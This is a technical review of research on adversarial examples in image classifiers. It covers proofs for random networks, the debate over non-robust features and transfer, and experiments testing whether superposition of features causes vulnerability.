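Mathematicians have proved that some networks have adversarial examples before any training. The linear case f(x) = b · x shows why. Here b is a random vector, and the input x has d values and is scaled to length √d. The output is typically about as large in size as the length of b. A step of length 1 along b, in the right direction, changes the output by exactly the length of b, which is usually enough to reverse its sign or nearly so. The step is 1/√d of the input's length, which is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

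Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove a similar result for fully connected networks with random weights. With two layers, such a network computes

f(x) = sum over i of a_i σ(w_i · x),

where σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU and the sign of f(x) is the label. The attack takes one step of size s:

x′ = x − s · sign(f(x)) · ∇f(x).

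As the number of inputs and the width of the network grow, the probability that this step changes the label approaches 100%, while the size of the step relative to the input approaches zero. Unlike earlier proofs, this one does not limit the network's width. It also requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input, which is a weaker condition than the one Sotoudeh and Thakur tested.

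Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the result to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. A simplified version of their proof uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The size of the output is at most some constant a.
2. The length of the gradient at the input is at least some constant C.
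3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at or above 2C/3 over that distance. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. The full theorem shows that one gradient step succeeds with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the relative size of the step is of order 1/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

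These networks are untrained, so patterns in training data can't be necessary for adversarial examples. Sabour and colleagues' experiments similarly showed that copying a feature vector doesn't require training. But we can conclude little from the theorems about trained networks. Montanari and Wu cite a proof for trained two-layer networks that covers at most about √d training examples. For CIFAR-10, that would be 55 of the 50,000 pictures in the training set.

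The theorems also don't explain why attacks transfer between networks. Montanari and Wu's analysis implies that a random network's gradient points in an almost random direction. For two such networks with 3,072 inputs, the cosine between their gradients would typically be about 0.02, so an attack on one would hardly affect the other. Trained networks are often vulnerable to the same attacks, and the most obvious thing they share is their data.

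### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many attacks exploit patterns that predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network uses it. They scale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and consider two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1.

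A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after the worst change δ in the allowed set Δ:

E[ inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here inf means the lowest value an attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some clearly positive ρ but fails the second even with γ = 0.

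Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a picture is 0.05 higher than average for one class and 0.05 lower for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added. No single value is enough to tell the classes apart, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 99.7% of the time. The scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.94. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.1 toward the other class, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, reverses the pattern and changes the usefulness to −0.94. The feature is therefore highly useful but not at all robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using this feature.

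Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case with two bell-shaped classes that differ only in their means. The standard classifier gives most weight to directions in which the classes differ consistently relative to their spread, even if the difference is tiny. When an attacker pays a price C for distance, the attack adds a loss of

sum over i of (1 + 1/(Cσ_i − 1))² − d,

where σ_i is the variance in direction i and d is the number of directions. With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the added loss is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, it is 36, because the attacker can exploit the narrow direction. In this model, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the shape of the data.

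### Learning from attacked images with wrong labels

To find out whether attacks really change useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on nothing but attacked images:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one in the list.
3. They used PGD to change the image slightly until the network gave it the target label.
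4. They labelled the changed image with the target class and trained a new network on these images.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, changes to each image were limited to an L2 length of 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by about 2 brightness steps out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean images, including a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

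| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and 11%. The networks must have learned something from the small changes that also helps with clean images.

The lower numbers in the last row are the stronger evidence. Under the fixed rule, every dog has the label "frog", so a network that learned from the visible dog would classify clean dogs as frogs. On CIFAR-10, the new network assigned 16.2% of clean images to the next class and 43.7% to the correct one. When Ilyas and colleagues built the same dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile patterns, the result reversed, and the network trained on that dataset assigned 65.5% of clean images to the next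 class and 5.8% to the correct one.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random targets. A small change to an image can also strengthen a robust feature a little. Since robust features start with no relation to the random labels, even a slight correlation can help the new network. After training on this dataset, a classifier that used only ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images. After training on the dataset with the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain the result for that dataset.

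The researcher Eric Wallace also objected, suggesting that the new network simply copies the old one from its answers. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the effect also appears when the two networks have different designs, so the new network isn't copying weights. If it copies the old network's features, that supports their claim, because copying features that were useless on clean images would not have produced an accurate network.

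### Removing the fragile patterns

In the companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They started with an adversarially trained network and computed the last feature vector of each training image x. They then changed an unrelated image until its vector matched, as in a feature adversary but without a limit on the change, and gave the new image the label of x. In principle, the new image contains only the features of x that the robust network uses. They then trained another network on these images without adversarial training. As a control, they built a second dataset from a standard network's feature vectors.

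| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a network this fragile.

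Later tests with larger budgets were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and measured 12.4% accuracy for a network trained on such a dataset. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% accuracy with a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 1.7, seven times the smaller budget in the table. Crawford and colleagues find that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues suspect that the data are not the only source of the weakness.

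### Why attacks transfer

If fragile patterns belong to the data, networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses such a pattern will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the images attacked towards the next class and measured its accuracy on clean images. They also measured how often attacks on the original network fooled an ordinary network of each design. The designs with the highest accuracy were also fooled most often.

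Linearity and fragile patterns can both help explain why attacks work. In the example with 3,072 faint signals, the attack works because the classifier is linear and small changes add up, while the data determine which direction matters. But Ilyas and colleagues consider linearity an insufficient explanation, because attackers can find adversarial examples where the linear approximation fails, and less linear networks have not proved more robust.

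### Attacks that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that avoid shared patterns. Besides the network f under attack, he trained ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. He then changed each image to reduce

loss(f, x, target class) + average over i of loss(f_i, x, correct class).

The first term makes the attacked network give the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he compared these attacks with ordinary PGD and then repeated the relabelling experiment, replacing each class with the next.

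| Measure | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gives the same wrong label in a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: correct class for clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: next class for clean images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attacks are almost as effective against the original network, but they don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. They exploit what he calls bugs, which are quirks of one set of weights. In this test, even the network trained on PGD images chose the next class more often than the correct one, unlike Ilyas and colleagues' network. Whether a network prefers fragile patterns to visible ones therefore depends on the details of the attack.

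Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. When he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The weakness in this task comes from overfitting, the early explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues had considered unnecessary.

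Goh, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), also criticises Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, pointing out that adding a useless, fragile signal to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has such features. Engstrom and colleagues accept Goh's point but reply that the relabelling experiment rules out this case, because if attacks reversed only the useless signal, the robust feature would teach the new network the wrong labels.

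The online journal *Distill* published these exchanges as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In their response, Engstrom and colleagues argue that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as networks also rely on useful but fragile patterns. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data are the only cause. They see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the attacks that didn't transfer. This defence holds up well, but the thesis it supports is weaker than their paper's title suggests.

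### Do other training methods use these patterns?

A pattern can predict the labels in a training set even if it has nothing to do with what the pictures show. Li and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to all the training images of one class. They argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They tested this with three training methods. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove noise. After training a network with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to its feature vectors.

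Li and colleagues trained networks on either robust or non-robust features, then divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained with the same method on the original images. Across ordinary training with labels and three other methods, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between three different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

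This result narrows the explanation of transfer, since similar data are evidently not enough if the training methods differ. It is weaker evidence that the features aren't real. Li and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels, so the features were bound to help predict labels, and the other methods were less likely to learn them. The disagreement is partly about whether "real" means predictive or informative about the picture's content.

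Recent work suggests that non-robust features also matter outside attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images, where they look like noise to people. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images. If so, patterns that raise average accuracy can also cause errors on unaltered inputs.

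### Weak attacks and strong attacks

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs and how often they exploit shared features. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs and measured how far an attack on the first network moved this average. They divided this distance by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack moves the other networks' average output about as far as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means the attack exploits a bug in one network.

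On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with very small budgets exploited bugs. Above a certain budget, most attacks changed features that the networks shared. Exploiting bugs therefore seems to require smaller changes, but PGD tends to exploit features when the budget is large enough.

The two kinds of attack also differ in how well they survive small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time and went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

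Crawford and colleagues expect most attacks to fall on a spectrum between exploiting flaws and exploiting real patterns in the data. Their score can also misclassify a flaw as a real pattern, because it counts any weakness shared by the five networks as a feature of the data. Networks of the same design might share a weakness for another reason, such as the way they pack features into overlapping directions.

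## Does packing many features into few dimensions create the weakness?

The toy network has four classes but only two hidden neurons, and FGSM succeeded against it because of that shortage of room. Its logits for the first two classes are z_1 = x1 − x3 and z_2 = x2 − x4, so class 2's lead over class 1 is

z_2 − z_1 = (x2 − x1) + (x3 − x4).

The first bracket is the comparison that should decide between the two classes. The second is interference, the false signal that inputs 3 and 4 add because their directions overlap with those of classes 1 and 2. For the original input (0.60, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05), the brackets are −0.10 and 0, and class 1 wins. The attack adds (−0.03, +0.03, +0.03, −0.03), which gives (0.57, 0.53, 0.08, 0.02). The brackets become −0.04 and +0.06, so class 2 wins by 0.02, although x1 is still the largest input.

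With four hidden neurons, each class could have its own axis. The logits would then equal the inputs, the second bracket would vanish, and the same change would leave class 1 ahead by 0.04. No attack on that network could succeed, because its answer changes only when a different input becomes the largest. This difference between the two networks is the basic argument that superposition, the packing of more features than dimensions into overlapping directions, causes the weakness.

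### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues derive the strongest possible attack on networks of this kind. Let W_e be the matrix that turns the input into the feature vector, so that h = W_e x. Its column v_i is the direction in which input i moves h. The attacker wants class t to overtake the correct class s, and looks for the change δ, with an L2 length of at most ε, that raises z_t − z_s the most. Since δ moves the feature vector by W_e δ, it raises the lead by

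(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

g · δ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖.

The left side reaches this limit when δ points along g and uses the whole budget, so the best attack is

δ = ε g / ‖g‖.

Entry i of g is v_i · w_t − v_i · w_s, the difference between input i's overlaps with the two class vectors. If each input's direction is perpendicular to every class vector except its own, only the entries for s and t are nonzero. Otherwise, the attacker can also use inputs unrelated to either class.

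In the toy network, w_2 − w_1 = (−1, 1) and g = (−1, 1, 1, −1), and the FGSM step points along g. A step of length ε in that direction raises class 2's score relative to class 1's by 2ε, so any length above 0.05 is enough to make the network choose class 2. An attacker who could change only x1 and x2 would need a length of 0.071, which would make x2 larger than x1, so class 2 would be the correct answer.

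Stevinson and colleagues tested whether PGD finds this attack by training networks of several sizes to identify the class with the most evidence. The cosine similarity between PGD's changes and the formula's was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0. A version with biases and a ReLU at the output gave the same figures for the two larger sizes.

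In a linear network, g is the gradient of z_t − z_s, and PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so the two should roughly agree whether or not any features overlap. Attacks that don't compute the gradient are a better test. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing outputs for nearby inputs, scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the two larger sizes. Square Attack, a form of random search, scored 0.55 on the largest.

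### Overlap that does no harm

Overlapping directions don't always make a network vulnerable. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with input directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other and class vectors equal to those directions. The cosine between any two of them is −1/2, so

z_1 = x1 − ½x2 − ½x3,
z_2 = x2 − ½x1 − ½x3.

Subtracting the second from the first gives z_1 − z_2 = 1.5(x1 − x2). The third input lowers both logits by the same amount, so its interference cancels. The same happens for every pair:

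z_i − z_j = 1.5(x_i − x_j).

The largest input always has the highest logit, so the network never makes a mistake. For x = (0.60, 0.50, 0.05), the logits are 0.325, 0.175 and −0.50, and changing x3 cannot affect which of the first two is higher. The network still has more features than dimensions, and every pair of directions overlaps.

Interference helps an attacker only when the overlaps are unequal. In the four-class toy network, the direction of input 3 is opposite to class vector 1 and at a right angle to class vector 2, so raising x3 lowers the class 1 logit without changing the class 2 logit.

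Equal overlaps are possible for any number of classes C, but only with at least C − 1 dimensions. In C − 1 dimensions, this is the evenly spread arrangement that Papyan and colleagues observed in neural collapse. With one input per class and C − 2 dimensions or fewer, a linear network must make mistakes, because some change u leaves the feature vector the same without changing all inputs equally. If we start with equal inputs and either add or subtract a little of u, we get two sets of inputs with the same feature vector but different correct answers. In the toy network, (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) both have the feature vector (0, 0), but x1 and x3 are largest in the first and x2 and x4 are largest in the second.

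Stevinson and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions is not enough to predict an attack. In a network with two dimensions, they place v_1 at (1, 0), v_2 at (0, 1), and v_3 halfway between them, at 45 degrees. An attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change x3, because v_3 overlaps equally with v_1 and v_2. If v_3 is at −45 degrees instead, still in two dimensions, the entry for x3 in g is −1.41, compared with −1 and 1 for the first two inputs, and x3 becomes the most useful input to change.

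### Packing more features into a small network

Elhage and colleagues first connected superposition with adversarial examples in 2022, using small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the first output's input weights look like (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …), and an attacker can change the output more by slightly raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. If 100 features have random directions in 20 dimensions, the weights on the other 99 inputs have an average size of about 0.18. Changing every input by 0.01 can then change the first output, before its bias and ReLU, by about 0.19, compared with 0.01 without superposition.

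In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains about attacks in practice because other theories were also convincing.

Gorton and Lewis extended the idea to networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden neurons. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, with features active anywhere from 100% to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, which they measured as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden neurons. This is roughly the number of features per dimension, because each learned feature's weight vector has a length of about 1. For example, a network that has learned 60 features scores about 3.

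They then attacked each network with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a clear dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but a likely reason is that the only overlaps in such pairs are negative. Activating one feature can suppress its partner, but it can't make an absent feature appear, because the ReLU removes negative readings.

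Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the network, which partly confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide part of the effect, since sparser inputs keep more ReLUs off and leave an attacker fewer active units to exploit. They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often even more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so that number doesn't fully explain their robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the feature directions also matters.

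In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studied this question using the same small network. Networks learned fewer features under adversarial training. In a second test, 30 features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Elimadi identifies these with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. But the length of the input sets the attack budget, and the strong features account for most of that length. The budget is therefore roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can have. Since an attacker can erase or fake any weak feature with that budget, we should expect the network to stop representing them.

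Stevinson and colleagues varied the compression more directly, by changing the number of classes while keeping the number of hidden neurons fixed. The table shows the accuracy of their networks under attack.

| Hidden neurons | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

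In a separate test without compression, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget. This seems to conflict with the accuracy figures for one class per neuron, which are below 100%. The paper does not explain the difference, but the two results probably measure different things. The separate test counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same, whereas the accuracy figures may also include cases where the attack made another class correct.

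Another experiment kept one class vector at a right angle to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula for g predicts. This result and the test without compression are convincing evidence that interference causes the errors in these small networks.

### Why an attack on one network fools another

The same geometry can explain transfer. Suppose a second toy network pairs the inputs differently:

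h = (x1 − x4, x2 − x3),

with class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). For the original input, its feature vector is again (0.55, 0.45), and class 1 wins by 0.10. The attack built on the first network gives it (0.57 − 0.02, 0.53 − 0.08), which is also (0.55, 0.45). The changes that reinforced each other in the first network cancel exactly in the second.

Rotating the first network has no such effect. If a rotation Q turns all its input directions and class vectors together, the best attack becomes

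(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

because QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged. Networks with the same overlaps are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks, even if their individual neurons look quite different.

Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the training data determine which overlaps a network learns, because features that often occur together interfere most often and need to be kept apart. They trained ten networks from different random starting weights on each of three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner whose inputs became active at the same time. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring were often active together. The similarity column below gives the correlation between two networks' lists of class-vector cosines, for 6 classes in 2 dimensions.

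| Training data | Similarity of overlaps between networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

This connects to the earlier dispute over whether attacks exploit flaws or real patterns. When the inputs are independent, the arrangement of features depends largely on the random starting weights, and attacks hardly transfer between networks, like those Nakkiran built to exploit the quirks of a single network. Networks share weaknesses when the structure of the data determines the arrangement. Like Ilyas and colleagues' account, this one traces transfer to the training data, but here the data affect how the directions are arranged inside the network, and the attacked inputs need not be evidence for the wrong class.

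Matching overlaps are sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same function from different feature vectors. If the first computes w · φ(x), the second can use the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q can change the angles between directions as well as rotate them. Both networks still give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input works equally well on both. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the input directions and class vectors nearly coincide, so networks with different overlaps also compute different functions. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of matching overlaps from the effect of matching functions.

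The distinction matters for attacks that bypass the input. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They then looked for one change that would give 20 images of a class a chosen wrong label. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked as well on new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. When they changed a hidden layer's activations directly, the attack worked on the original networks but rarely on new ones. In theory, if two networks' feature vectors differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, a change designed for the first typically has only about 4% of its effect on the second, and in a random direction. Changing the pixels avoids this problem because each network converts the change into its own feature vectors.

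### Does the geometry explain attacks on image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, which here classify images by processing them as a series of patches, with a narrow layer just before the classification head. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. They tested whether overlaps between class vectors predict an attack's side effects. In one example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

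For an attack from class s to class t, the geometry of the head predicts a side effect on every other class c in proportion to

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s).

They compared this with how strongly the pixel change δ pushes up the logit of c,

a_c = (∂z_c/∂x) · δ,

and calculated the correlation between the two, leaving out s and t, which would have made the match look better than it is. The budget was 2/255.

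| Dimensions before the head | Average overlap between class vectors | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap here is the absolute value of the cosine. The correlation falls as the layer widens, as the theory predicts. Poor accuracy in the narrowest network does not explain this, because ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, reached 94.5% accuracy with two dimensions, and its correlation also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33.

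The correlation is high in two dimensions partly because all ten logits then depend on just two numbers. An attack that moves the feature vector towards one class vector necessarily moves it towards or away from the others, by amounts that depend on how much the class vectors overlap. The correlation is therefore better evidence of how an attack spreads to other classes than of why it succeeds.

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for superposition as a general explanation. Removing the compression removed the weakness in the small networks, but in the vision transformers the attacks were about as effective at every width. The attack changed the label of about 80% of correctly classified images with two dimensions and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to rule out a general lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images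 did improve with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the attack figures count equally against the idea that overlap in the head determines how vulnerable these classifiers are.

With ten dimensions, the class vectors may be close to the harmless arrangement. If ten class vectors are spread as evenly as possible, each pair has a cosine of −1/9, or an overlap of 0.11, and the measured average was 0.12. Equal overlaps would make r_c zero for every class other than s and t, so the geometry predicts a weak correlation. The attacks succeed anyway, so most of the weakness must come from outside the head. It could come from superposition in the earlier layers, but the features there have no known labels, and this method can't measure their overlaps.

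A layer can also use fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer, which left feature vectors of 384 numbers, and varied the weight decay, a standard training penalty that keeps weights small. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the feature vectors.

| Weight decay | Effective dimensions | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects |
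|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

Stronger weight decay thus reproduces the pattern of the narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this common training method may create adversarial weaknesses. But they report only the pattern of the attacks, not how often the attacks succeeded, and the narrow-layer results show that one can change a great deal without the other. The correlation was also weak at a weight decay of 0.1, the value they used in their other image experiments.

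The class vectors of separately trained transformers overlapped in similar ways. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between two networks' patterns ranged from 0.80 with ten dimensions to 0.99 with two, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. This could help attacks transfer, but Stevinson and colleagues report transfer rates only for the small networks. The similarity also seems to depend on the same classes being hard for each network to tell apart. When training started from a network already trained on millions of other pictures, accuracy was close to 100%, the class vectors were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs.

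### Looking for superposition in the earlier layers

Gorton and Lewis studied layers whose features are unknown by using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. They could not set the amount of superposition in a full-size network, so they tested only whether robustness affects superposition. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with three versions trained against increasingly large attacks. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' feature vectors more accurately.

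Gorton and Lewis take a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. A layer with more features gives the autoencoder more to reconstruct, and denser packing makes the features harder to tell apart. They say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possibility is that training against attacks removes fine detail, so the feature vectors vary in fewer ways. Any compression method would then do better, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Comparing the autoencoders with a simpler method, such as keeping only the directions with the most variance, would help test this.

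A good score also may not mean that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept autoencoders' dictionary directions close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

If attacks exploit interference, they should activate many features at once. In the last stage of the ordinary ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351, but FGSM barely changed it, so an attack doesn't have to activate many extra features in that stage. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD's greater strength, since it can exploit interference that builds up over several layers. PGD also keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so some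 of the extra activity may not be needed to change the label.

At least the autoencoders don't seem to filter out much of the attack. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on a version of CLIP by replacing the feature vectors of attacked images with an autoencoder's reconstructions, one layer at a time. Accuracy rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% in three of the layers and to 11% in the last one.

The most direct counter-evidence also comes from autoencoders. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure how evenly a layer uses its dictionary. They calculate each entry's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs, and define the number of effective features as

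F = exp( −sum over i of p_i log p_i ).

Four entries with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, they count as 1.2. Superposition is measured by dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of neurons. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the values calculated from the weights.

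If superposition causes vulnerability, training against attacks should reduce F, the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes did the opposite. When networks had only two classes to separate, F rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and otherwise reduce them.

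This could reconcile the two ResNet18 results. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10, so ResNet18 has much less spare capacity on ImageNet, where Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition. But the two papers also used different measures, and nobody has applied both to the same networks.

Bereska and colleagues present their findings as exploratory, and some don't fit the proposal. With three classes, for example, mild training against attacks increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Their measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, and it counts features without recording how their directions overlap. A network could therefore gain features and still become more robust if their directions were better arranged. The results do rule out the claim that robust networks always pack in fewer features.

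### Main cause or one cause among several?

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and they take seriously the possibility that it is the main one, partly because it could explain several other findings. They argue that attacks look like noise because they activate many unrelated features whose only connection is that they overlap with the target. They also argue that robust networks are easier to interpret because their neurons carry less interference. In an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, networks learned from attacked images with wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest this worked because the attacks contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful on clean images too.

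Superposition could be consistent with all these observations without being the main cause of any of them, and some adversarial examples don't seem to need it at all. Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition requires a feature vector from which a decoder could recover many packed features. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has no such vector, because it has one output and no hidden layer. Networks with random weights are also vulnerable, even though they have learned no features to pack.

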